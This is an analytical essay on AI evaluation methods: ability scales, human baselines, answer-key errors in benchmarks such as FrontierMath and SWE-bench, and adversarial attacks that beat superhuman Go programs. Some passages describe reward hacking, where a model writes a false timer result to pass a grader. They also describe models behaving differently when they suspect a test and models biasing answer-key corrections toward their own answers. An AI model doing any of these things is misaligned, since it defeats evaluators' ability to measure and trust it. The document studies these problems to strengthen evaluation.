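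Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them into hours. Once rescaled, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to measure the differences in ability between models well, even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

### Questions and challenges set by models

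When people can no longer write hard enough questions, models can write them, and an item response model can estimate their difficulty from other models' answers. Suppose a model writes 200 questions and five other models attempt each one several times. If all five always solve 90 of the questions and never solve 60 of them, only the other 50 help to compare the models' abilities. Evaluators should check a sample of the 60 unsolved questions for badly posed ones before treating all 60 as hard.

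A model has an advantage on questions it wrote, so evaluators should exclude its results on them. As with critics, they should also use models from several developers to write the questions. They can then use each author's questions to make a separate estimate of the models' abilities. If a model ranks first on one author's questions and fourth on another's, the ranking depends too much on who wrote the test.

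Models can also challenge one another directly, as in the critique contest of Marro and colleagues, where one model sets a question and another tries to answer it. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns wins and losses of this kind into ratings. It uses the item response formula with an opponent's rating in place of the difficulty:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's rating − B's rating)).

Chess ratings follow almost the same rule with larger numbers, and a player 200 points ahead should score about 76%. In a contest where models set questions for each other, each model needs two ratings, because a model may be good at answering questions but bad at setting them. A model with an answering rating of 2 should beat a questioner with a setting rating of 1 in 73% of rounds.

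These ratings can't show whether models in general are improving. If every model's answering and setting both improve by three points over a year, the answerer in this example will still win 73% of rounds, and the table of ratings will look the same. Organisers usually keep some old models and questions in the contest unchanged to correct for this. But once new models beat an old one every time, results against it no longer measure how much better they are, so organisers have to link each generation to the one before. The errors add up, so if each link is independently uncertain by 0.3 points, a chain of nine is uncertain by about 0.9.

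A single rating also hides differences in kind. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, all by the same margin. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts that every match is even, which is wrong for all three pairs. Organisers should therefore publish the results for each pair along with the ratings.

### Putting people back on the scale

Abilities and ratings rank models and predict which tasks each is likely to pass, but they aren't tied to anything outside the scale. If a model's ability rises from 2 to 3, its odds of passing any task on the scale go up by a factor of about 2.7. A hospital or a government can't tell from this whether the model can now do the work of a student or a professor. The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

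The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, even if the models never took the same tests. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it can combine so many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside measure, such as the time humans take to do a task, and that this also makes its scores harder to interpret.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to give the numbers a meaning by adding groups of people to the framework behind the index. It collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and treated each group as if it were another model. On 30 technical and scientific benchmarks, this produced a plausible order:

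| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5, the strongest model in the data | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The human positions are based on very little data, with only two to four scores for most groups. The list of technical benchmarks has two scores for top performers, both 90%. One is the best player's score on a benchmark called GeoBench, and the other is a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist's score on a set of mathematics problems. That set covered all levels of difficulty, but the list applies the score to the hardest level, where the medallist would probably have done worse. Groups with the same label can also score quite differently on the same test, as two groups of experts did on GPQA Diamond,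 the set of science questions, with 81.2% and 69.7%.

The order of the human groups also depends on which benchmarks are included. The Lab had removed eight of 38, and when it put them back, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Most of the eight test common sense, which is easy for people but has been hard for models. Because the scale measures difficulty for AI, average humans got a high ability estimate for scoring well on these tests. The experts had mostly taken hard science tests, so their common sense wasn't measured and didn't raise their estimates. When the Lab filled in some of the missing scores with guesses, most of the expert groups moved back above average humans.

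Removing the awkward benchmarks is defensible if the claim covers only technical questions, as the Lab says it does. But the failure shows that difficulty differs between people and models, so one scale can't describe both across all subjects. It also casts doubt on the Lab's forecast that models will reach the level of top performers by October 2027. The forecast's 95% interval, from May 2027 to March 2028, is very narrow for a target that rests on so few human scores.

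A commenter on the Lab's post objected to the group names because average people, skilled generalists and experts all still have jobs that models can't do. The Lab replied that real experts had taken these tests under time limits and scored lower than the leading models. Both are right, but the commenter's point matters more for readers who see only the chart. A label like "scored like the experts who took GPQA" would be clumsier than "domain expert" but much harder to misread.

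Better data would fix some of these problems. An evaluator could choose 60 tasks, from ones that almost anyone can do to ones that most specialists fail, and have every group of people and every model attempt all of them. Each group would then have a position on the scale that didn't depend on which tests it happened to take. The evaluator could also check whether the tasks that are hard for people are hard for models, and use separate scales where they aren't.

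When even the best people can't finish a task, evaluators have no human completion time to measure its difficulty by, but failed attempts can still provide a lower limit. If ten specialists each spend 40 hours on a task and none solves it, an evaluator can report that it takes such people more than 40 hours, as long as the task is known to be solvable. A model that passes many tasks like this is ahead of those specialists, although the results don't show by how much.

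## Finding errors in the answer key

As with the pharmacist's test, a few errors in the answer key hardly matter while models fail many questions. But once the best models are nearly always right, those errors cause most of the failures an evaluator sees.

### The score ceiling

Let a be a model's true accuracy, e the share of questions with a wrong key, and m the chance that a wrong answer to one of those questions matches the wrong key. If the model is equally accurate whether the key is right or wrong, then

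observed score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)em.

The first term counts correct answers to questions with a correct key. The second counts wrong answers that earn a point because the key contains the same mistake. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores about 81%. The second term is usually tiny. On a test with four options and random mistakes, m is one third, and the term adds only 0.3 points.

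Without the second term, a key with 10% errors has this effect:

| True accuracy | Observed score | Share of marked failures that are really correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 91% |

The model in the third row makes five times as many mistakes as the one in the last row, but their observed failure rates are 14.5% and 10.9%. An engineer who studied the better model's answers marked wrong to find out what it still can't do would spend about nine-tenths of the time on correct answers.

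If auditors find that 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%, and a less accurate model whose mistakes are random should score lower. A model that scores 94% must have matched at least four in ten of the wrong answers, which random mistakes would hardly ever do. The key may have leaked to the model, or the model may have learned the same misconceptions as the people who wrote the key. The auditors may also have counted some correct answers as wrong, so they should recheck the disputed ones before they accuse anyone of cheating.

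### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) collected specialist questions that leading models had failed to answer. Scale AI's leaderboard page for the exam describes an early round of corrections. Readers reported errors through a bug bounty, and in April 2025 the organisers removed the confirmed errors and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions. Models scored about the same as before.

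The bounty had missed many errors in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agent on the chemistry and biology questions, noticed mistakes, and had experts check the answers and the reasoning behind them. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a LessWrong post, reports that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects, plus or minus 3.7 points. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

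Selecting questions that models fail also increases the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. The organisers would keep 190 sound questions and probably all 50 faulty ones, which would raise the error rate from 5% to about 21%.

The organisers' own check, run after the FutureHouse audit, found an error rate of 18%. On a health-focused subset, the rate was 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. If every disputed key is wrong, these two rates and FutureHouse's 29% give score ceilings of 82%, 75% and 71%, so a model that scored 78% would be below the first ceiling and above the other two. Auditors should therefore publish their counting rule with the error rate. A contradiction in the literature is also weaker evidence of an error than a failed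 calculation, because the published paper may be wrong.

FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions, and other versions have followed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original exam among its legacy tests and now uses HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes HLE-Rolling, a version that its maintainers keep correcting, for use when models "hit the noise ceiling" of the original. The maintainers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Correcting keys tends to raise a strong model's score and adding harder questions lowers it, so the difference between a model's old and new scores doesn't show how much the corrections changed the score. Publishing a third score, on the corrected questions alone, would help.

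### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Tiers 1–3 range from difficult undergraduate problems to early doctoral research. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4, often condensing several weeks of research into one problem. As late as October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cited an estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty.

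The true figure was about six times as high. Most of the problems were private, so fewer people could notice mistakes, but errors could go unreported in public problems too. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, points out that the first public sample problem contained a meaningless formula that apparently nobody had reported. The problem's author confirmed the error.

OpenAI eventually noticed more errors than expected while testing its models, as henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI then started an independent audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspect problems, and mathematicians reviewed them one by one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the outcome, published in June 2026:

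| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If every fault in the old version of Tier 4 had denied a correct solver the point, a perfect solver would have scored about 62%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on that version. Dividing 0.38 by 0.62 gives a true accuracy of about 61%. This is probably too high, because some of the faults may have been harmless, but the old score could still have been well below the model's true accuracy.

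On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The best score at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Progress this large is certainly real, but part of the rise from 38% to 83% comes from the repairs. To separate that part from the models' progress, a tester would have to run the same model on both versions.

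Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 saturated. Across all models and attempts, AI has now solved every problem in it at least once, and Astra solved the last. That problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier AI solutions tended to use numerical shortcuts, while Astra's approach was close to Pantone's own. At launch, models had solved only three problems between them, and those solutions relied on correct but unjustified assumptions.

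Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so Astra's 97.6% is 40 correct answers and Fable 5's 90.2% is 37. The two models disagree on at most five problems, too few to show that either is better. One error in the answer key would be enough to explain why Astra did not reach 100%.

### Coding tests that reject working code

Coding benchmarks use hidden tests instead of a written answer key, and a faulty test can fail a program that does everything the task asked for. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. Engineers chose them from 1,699 candidates after three people checked each one.

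OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the task never mentioned. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a solution that used any other name failed before the test checked its behavior. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

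The 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed, since the audit left out 362 tasks. If correct solutions would fail all 82, a model that solved every task correctly would score at most 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, as well as the software version that introduced it. It had evidently seen material about the fix in training.

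OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead of correcting the tests or publishing a new ranking. It later withdrew that recommendation after its audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

Models had already scored 80.3% on those tasks, well above the apparent ceiling of 70%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. This kind of fault raises scores without lowering the ceiling, so the e in the formula should count only the tasks on which a correct solution fails. Auditors should report overly strict tests and overly lenient ones separately.

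### Reviewing only the failures

OpenAI chose its 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them. That was an efficient way to show that the benchmark was no longer useful, but it would be a poor way to repair one. Correctly reviewing only a model's failures can raise its score but never lower it, because nobody checks for wrong answers that were marked correct.

Two models, A and B, take a test of 200 questions, and the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. Each model correctly answers 166 of the 180 questions where the key is right. On the other 20, each gives the right answer to 14 and the key's wrong answer to six, but A and B repeat different mistakes. Each model therefore answers 180 questions correctly, or 90%, but scores 172, or 86%, against the key.

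The tester reviews the 28 questions that A failed, finds 14 wrong keys and corrects them, which raises A's score to 186. The tester never reviews the six wrong keys that A agreed with, so A keeps those points. B gains eight points from the corrections but loses six points that it had earned by matching the old wrong keys, and finishes on 174.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original key | 86% | 86% |
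| After a review of A's failures | 93% | 87% |
| After a review of every question | 90% | 90% |

The tester has corrected 14 answers in the key without making a mistake, yet has given model A a six-point lead over an equally good model. If A's developer ran the review, this could happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

In a mild case from January 2026, Epoch AI fixed two faulty FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the faults were found during an evaluation of GPT-5.2. Two versions of that model gained credit for both problems, and three other OpenAI entries gained credit for one. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the old answers. The other had a faulty statement, so models had to try it again, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that only models with Tier 4 scores above 10% got a new attempt. That limit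 saved money and probably changed little, since one problem was worth about two points, but weaker models had no chance to gain them.

Reviewing B's failures as well would have caught all 20 wrong keys in the example, because the two models shared no mistakes. In practice, models do share some mistakes, so the tester also has to check questions that every model appears to have got right. A's original 172 passes include six with wrong keys, and a random sample of 50 passes has an 88% chance of including at least one of those six.

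### Auditing questions the auditors cannot answer

Auditors who can't solve a problem can still show that its answer key is wrong. Suppose a key gives a formula for the number of ways to arrange n objects under some complicated rule. Nobody on the team can derive the formula, but a short program lists every arrangement of four objects and finds 13, where the formula gives 12. This counterexample shows that the key is wrong, and a student could confirm it.

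An audit of a whole test could proceed like this:

1. Several models from different developers solve every question without seeing the key. Where possible, they or the auditors also use a second method, such as a numerical calculation.
2. The same models then receive the key and the author's reasoning, and search for a specific error, such as a missing assumption or a false step. They do this for every question, including those where they agreed with the key.
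3. People with relevant training confirm or reject each alleged error. They don't have to know the right answer to do this.
4. The auditors draw a random sample of questions on which the models and the key agree, and check them as carefully as the disputed ones.
5. The original author, or someone who hasn't seen the models' answers, works out each replacement key. The organisers then regrade every model and publish the old and new scores together.

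The SWE-Bench Pro audit illustrates the third step. A program using AI first flagged 286 tasks. Five engineers then studied each one and formed a judgment from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the AI's analysis. In a separate review, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. The engineers called 249 tasks broken, and the separate review called 200 broken. But nobody asked the engineers to review the 445 tasks that the program had passed, so neither count includes errors it missed. The sample in the fourth step would have given an estimate of how many there were.

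Some disputes will remain unresolved because nobody can confirm either the key or the objection. These questions are likely to be among the hardest, so deleting them would probably make the test easier. Epoch AI may have made Tier 4 easier when it removed seven of the 50 original problems, or 14%. Organisers can keep such questions in a separate group and report the score with and without them. If five of 45 questions are unresolved and a model is right on 38 of the other 40, its score on all 45 is between 84% and 96%.

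### When models help to correct the key

One criticism of such an audit is that the models will change the key in their own favour. A model mostly flags answers that differ from its own. If the reviewers can't solve the problem, a confident, well-written argument may persuade them to replace a correct answer with the model's mistake. The model then gains a point for a wrong answer, as do later models that make the same mistake because of similar training.

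Models helped find errors in FrontierMath's answer key, so their own mistakes could have entered it. OpenAI funded the benchmark and noticed the errors, one of its models helped search for more, and another now has the highest score. Anthropic's models, one of which also helped in the search, come next. But a model's mistake could reach the key only if a mathematician's review missed it, and on most of these problems two solvers are unlikely to reach the same answer by accident. Every Tier 4 key now matches at least one model's answer. It seems much more likely that nearly all of the keys are right than that the revision introduced mistakes that later models repeated, though only a check by people who saw none of the models' work could rule out a few such mistakes.

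The coding audit offers some reassurance about a different risk, that models will call good tasks broken, because the engineers found more faults than the AI agents did among the same tasks. But the engineers and agents only judged whether each task was broken. They didn't have to choose a new answer, which is the step where a model has the most opportunity to favour its own.

Evaluators can measure how often reviewers accept false objections to the answer key. They take 20 questions whose keys they know are right, have a model write the most convincing objection it can to each, and mix these with the objections under review. If the reviewers accept five of the 20, they are probably also accepting about a quarter of the other false objections. If there were 30 of those, the reviewers would replace seven or eight correct answers with wrong ones.

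Other safeguards take less effort. Organisers can show reviewers the alleged error but withhold the model's name and proposed answer. A developer whose model is in the ranking can leave the search to other companies' models. The organisers can also record which model raised each objection, then recalculate the ranking without the corrections from each developer's models in turn. If a company's model leads only when corrections from that company's models count, readers should distrust the lead. Refusing all help from models would be a mistake, since people working without them had put FrontierMath's error rate at 7%.

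### What a claim of 99% reliability needs

A buyer may need a model that is right at least 99% of the time, for example to check prescriptions without a pharmacist reading each one. A model that is right 99.5% of the time meets that requirement, but against a key with 1% errors it scores about 98.5% and appears to fail. A model with a true accuracy of 98.5% gets the same score against a perfect key. If only 0.1% of the key's answers are wrong, the better model scores 99.4%, and the tester can tell the two apart.

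Errors in the answer key also undermine the simplest way to prove reliability, a long run without failures. A model that is right 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 questions in a row, so a clean run of 300 is good evidence that a model is more than 99% accurate. But if 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model also has only about a 5% chance of a clean run. Reviewing its failures, about three on average, would show that its answers were correct. The tester would still need to check the passes, because a model that gives the same wrong answers as the key could have a clean run without being reliable.

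Showing that an answer key is accurate enough takes a lot of checking. If auditors examine n randomly chosen answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 1%, they need to check 300 answers without finding an error, and to show that it is below 0.1%, they need to check 3,000. Even if a perfect audit found no errors in the 41 private problems in Tier 4, it would show only that the error rate is below about 7%.

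Few teams can pay experts to check 3,000 difficult answers. A tester who needs to support a claim of 99% accuracy should therefore use tasks built from a known answer, such as factoring problems, where the subject allows. A program can generate thousands of these with no wrong answers in the key, unless the program has a bug.

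## Testing the claim that a model is better than people

Even with a perfect answer key, a superhuman score shows only that one model beat a particular group of people on particular tasks. Before concluding more, a reader has to check whether the people had enough time and reason to try, and whether the model had seen the answers or found a way to pass without doing the work.

### Who the people were and how they worked

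Declerck and colleagues found that the human baselines of older language benchmarks had problems beyond low pay and small samples. SQuAD, a reading test, advised its workers to answer five questions every two minutes. Its first version then took one worker's answer as the human answer and graded it against the other workers' answers, so people could lose marks for choosing a longer phrase than the others. Errors in the answer keys can also hurt people more than models. One passage in SuperGLUE says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the key, washing your hair with it is bad. A model can learn patterns in such labels from training examples that a person who has only read the passage hasn't seen. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks didn't support claims of superhuman ability. They added that they couldn't claim the opposite, because the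 baselines were too flawed to settle the question.

Later guidance turned these complaints into checklists. K. L. Wei and colleagues published recommendations for human baselines in 2025, and McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew on them for a reporting standard. The standard covers tests of whether models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, but its questions about people apply to almost any subject:

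| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many people took the test, and what were their qualifications? | Small groups give unreliable averages, and "expert" can mean many things |
| How did the tester find them? | People from a single laboratory may share the same gaps |
| Did they take the same test as the model? | Testers sometimes shorten the human version to save money |
| How much time did they have, and which tools? | People who lack their usual software may do worse than they would at work |
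| What did they gain by doing well? | Bored or badly paid people make avoidable mistakes |
| Which human score is the comparison, and how uncertain is it? | A model can beat the average person and lose to the best one |

Specialists can also score well below their best when a test goes outside their specialty. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, microbiologists average 71.2% on one group of biology questions and 58.3% on another. A model that scored 65% on both would score below them on the first group and above them on the second. Developers have been slow to publish such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found that the reports covered many of its items inconsistently and some not at all.

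The right comparison group depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, because it is meant to compare AI with people in general. They would get the same instructions and tools as the model, and the result would be the percentage of them that the model outperforms. That sample would be far too weak to test a claim that a model is better than accountants or surgeons at their work.

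Beating everyone in a sample is also limited evidence that a model is better than people in general. If a model is better than a share s of some population, the chance that it beats n randomly chosen members is sⁿ. Since 0.78¹² is about 0.05, beating 12 out of 12 supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the model is better than at least 78% of that population. Supporting a claim of 99% with the same confidence would require beating about 300 people without a loss, and no sample can establish that a model is better than everyone.

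McCaslin and colleagues accept that a human baseline may be illegal, too expensive, or pointless because weaker models are already far ahead of experts. In those cases, they ask for another point of comparison, such as a stronger model or a threshold that a panel of experts agreed on. If testers compare each model only with another model, every new release can look like a small step while the total change becomes very large.

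### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a comparison from October 2026 that answers many of the questions in the checklist. Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce data for AI developers, tested 12 licensed accountants averaging about five and a half years' experience. They worked through four scenarios from the end of a company's accounting month. Each required them to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results, without using AI.

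The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. The model cost $0.21 per grading criterion met. The accountants cost $10.35 per criterion at the median US wage for their profession, or 49 times as much.

Here too, whether a model beats people can depend on which human score it is compared with. Individual human scores ranged from 0% to about 90%. GPT-5, an older model, scored about 69% on the same tasks, well above the average accountant but below the highest human score. Opus 5 scored higher than every individual, so the choice of human score makes no difference for that model, though nobody measured how a team would score.

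A gap of 63 points is too large to be due to chance, even with only 12 accountants. If their averages had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the margin of error on the 37% would be about 13 points either way. It is harder to say what the 37% means.

Barton gives several reasons not to read the score as the share of an accountant's job that people do correctly. The tasks came from a benchmark whose authors had deliberately made them hard for models by adding realistic requirements that are easy to overlook, and one oversight could spoil many later figures. Suppose an accountant does almost everything right on a task with 14 criteria but misses a $4,000 invoice. The total expenses, the month's profit and eight other figures are then wrong, so the accountant scores four out of 14, or 29%.

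In an office, a colleague might well spot the missing invoice, and correcting the table would take a few minutes, but the accountants in the study had no colleagues to ask. They also had no earlier experience of the company, so they didn't know things they would learn in a real job, such as which supplier always bills late. Opus 5 lacked that experience too, but it can read a whole set of files much faster than a newcomer. Barton also notes that the tasks tested what models do best, such as following detailed instructions, and left out work such as talking to clients.

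The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-career accountant about 55%. The participants averaged 37%, which is consistent with Barton's description of them as junior, but some readers may not consider a licensed accountant with more than five years' experience junior. Barton's summary doesn't say how the participants were recruited, what they were paid or what time limit they had, all of which could have affected their scores.

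Mercor also has a commercial interest in the subject. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired 30,000 contractors in a year, and Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks for licensing. Dramatic results about AI and professional work are good publicity for Mercor. But Barton states the caveats prominently and writes that Mercor considered not publishing because it feared people would misinterpret the results. The study is good evidence that Opus 5 is better than accountants like these at finding and combining figures from unfamiliar files when they work alone. To support a broader claim, an independent team could repeat the study with accountants who know the company and have a colleague to check their work.

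### What 20 successes prove

The usual formula for a margin of error breaks down at a perfect score. It depends on how much the results vary, and 20 identical results don't vary at all, so it gives 100% plus or minus zero. Resampling the results gives the same false certainty. A better method is to find the lowest true success rate at which a perfect run would still be reasonably likely. A model with a true rate p succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ if its attempts are independent. Setting this to 5% gives

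p = 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 attempts, p is 0.86. A model that succeeds 86% of the time would produce a perfect run of 20 about once in 20 tries, so the result supports a true rate above about 86% with 95% confidence. This is still far above the accountants' average, but it leaves room for a failure in every seven or eight attempts. A single failure lowers the limit considerably in a short test:

| Attempts | Lower limit with no failures | Lower limit with one failure |
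|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |
| 300 | 99.0% | 98.4% |

The need for so many attempts is one reason METR doesn't report the length of task that a model can complete 99% of the time. METR would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could badly distort the result.

The 86% also assumes that the 20 attempts are independent, and they probably aren't. They cover only four tasks, or five attempts per task on average, and Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data showed that repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent attempts would carry the same information:

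effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the total number of attempts, m is the number per task and r is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With five attempts at each of four tasks, a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 6.7 effective attempts, and the lower limit falls to roughly 64%. If every attempt at a task always has the same result, only four are left and the limit is 47%. The right limit for the accounting test is therefore probably well below 86%.

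Even the 47% applies only to tasks like the four in the study, which were simplified versions of tasks from a larger benchmark. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Opus 5 met 54.5% of the criteria on the full benchmark, plus or minus 3.9 points. When the benchmark came out in July 2026, *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reported that for 58% of its 160 tasks, all nine models had failed on every attempt. In a typical failure, a model found a discrepancy early but left it out of the final journal entry.

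The lower score, 54.5%, shows that a perfect score on four short tasks is a poor guide to how a model will do on longer ones. It doesn't show that accountants would beat Opus 5 on the full benchmark, because they might do even worse than 37% on the harder versions. Barton writes that some benchmark tasks now take several experts tens of hours to build, and that one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help.

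### Leaks, exploited graders and repeated tries

A model's score can also be too high because the answers have leaked into its training data. Declerck and colleagues cite an older model, BART, that answered questions from memory. Its accuracy was 76% on questions it had seen in training, but below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. On the questions it had seen, BART would have looked very knowledgeable compared with people who hadn't seen the answers.

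Evaluators can look for leaks by writing new questions of the same kind. Mercor has done this for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. On the public version, GPT-6 Sol scored 89.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.5% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6%. On the extended version, they scored 63.2%, 60.5% and 73.0%, so the model with the lowest public score scored highest. Leaks could explain both the drop and the change in order, but so could harder questions that suit some models better than others.

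People can help separate these explanations even if they are much weaker than the models. Suppose a group with no access to the answers scores 40% on both the public and the new questions. The two sets are about equally hard for people, so a drop of 28 points in a model's score would be good evidence of a leak. If the people's score also drops sharply, the new questions are probably harder. A tester can also remove the information that a task requires. On some tests of whether one sentence follows from another, models have done surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because words such as "not" in the second hinted at the answer. If a model still gets the right totals in an accounting test without the company's files, it must be getting those totals from somewhere else.

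A model can sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model asked to speed up a program might find the file where the timer stores its result and write a smaller number in it. METR looks for reward hacking in every evaluation of a model's time horizon, which involves six runs of each task and about 1,000 runs in total. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to rescore them before METR calculates the result. They also check whether the model had enough tokens, since a model that runs out can score too low. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, although the runs should need only about a day. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the passes that nobody flagged, because some hacks look like ordinary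 work.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Testers should therefore have fewer runs to rescore, but they still have to check for cheating, because even a few undetected cheats can decide a close comparison. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

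Repeated attempts can make a mediocre result look impressive. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, but almost no chance of solving it all eight times. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for Mercor's accounting benchmark. The top scores were 21.5% of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts and 2.6% solved all eight times.

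Counting the best of a model's eight attempts is fair if the model can identify the best one, as it can when a proof checker accepts only one. A company using a model to close its books has no answer key for picking the right version. If the test uses an answer key to pick the model's best attempt but gives people only one try, the comparison favours the model. The tester can either give people the same number of tries or make the model submit a single answer.

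A model's score also depends on its spending limit. In Mercor's tests, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the accounting criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with $50. Even $50 is far less than an accountant's pay for a day, so the larger budget seems fair in a comparison with people. Anyone who reports that a model is both better and cheaper should take the score and the cost from the same runs.

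### Programs that beat champions and lose to simple tricks

Go provides the clearest example of a superhuman player with a serious weakness. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human champion. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an attacking program that played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own moves. The attacker couldn't see KataGo's internal workings, but it could query KataGo's neural network for its top move in any position.

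The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo used. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, which found a different weakness. KataGo would form a large ring of stones and fail to detect that the ring was in danger until the attacker captured it. The new attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

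Both attackers were weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat them. The second attacker's strategy was simple enough for human experts to learn, and they used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. A rating based on ordinary games would wrongly suggest that a program that beats champions also beats anyone who loses to amateurs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. New attackers beat all three:

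- **Training on known traps:** The improved KataGo could deal with the original attacker. But a new one won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence:** After nine rounds, the program rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move.
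- **A different kind of neural network:** Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design that came from image recognition. The new program played at a professional level and still lost to attacks involving rings.

The defences made the programs harder to beat, especially when the programs searched further ahead. A newer version of KataGo may be more secure than the one from May 2024. But most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same trick, which beginners can easily learn to avoid.

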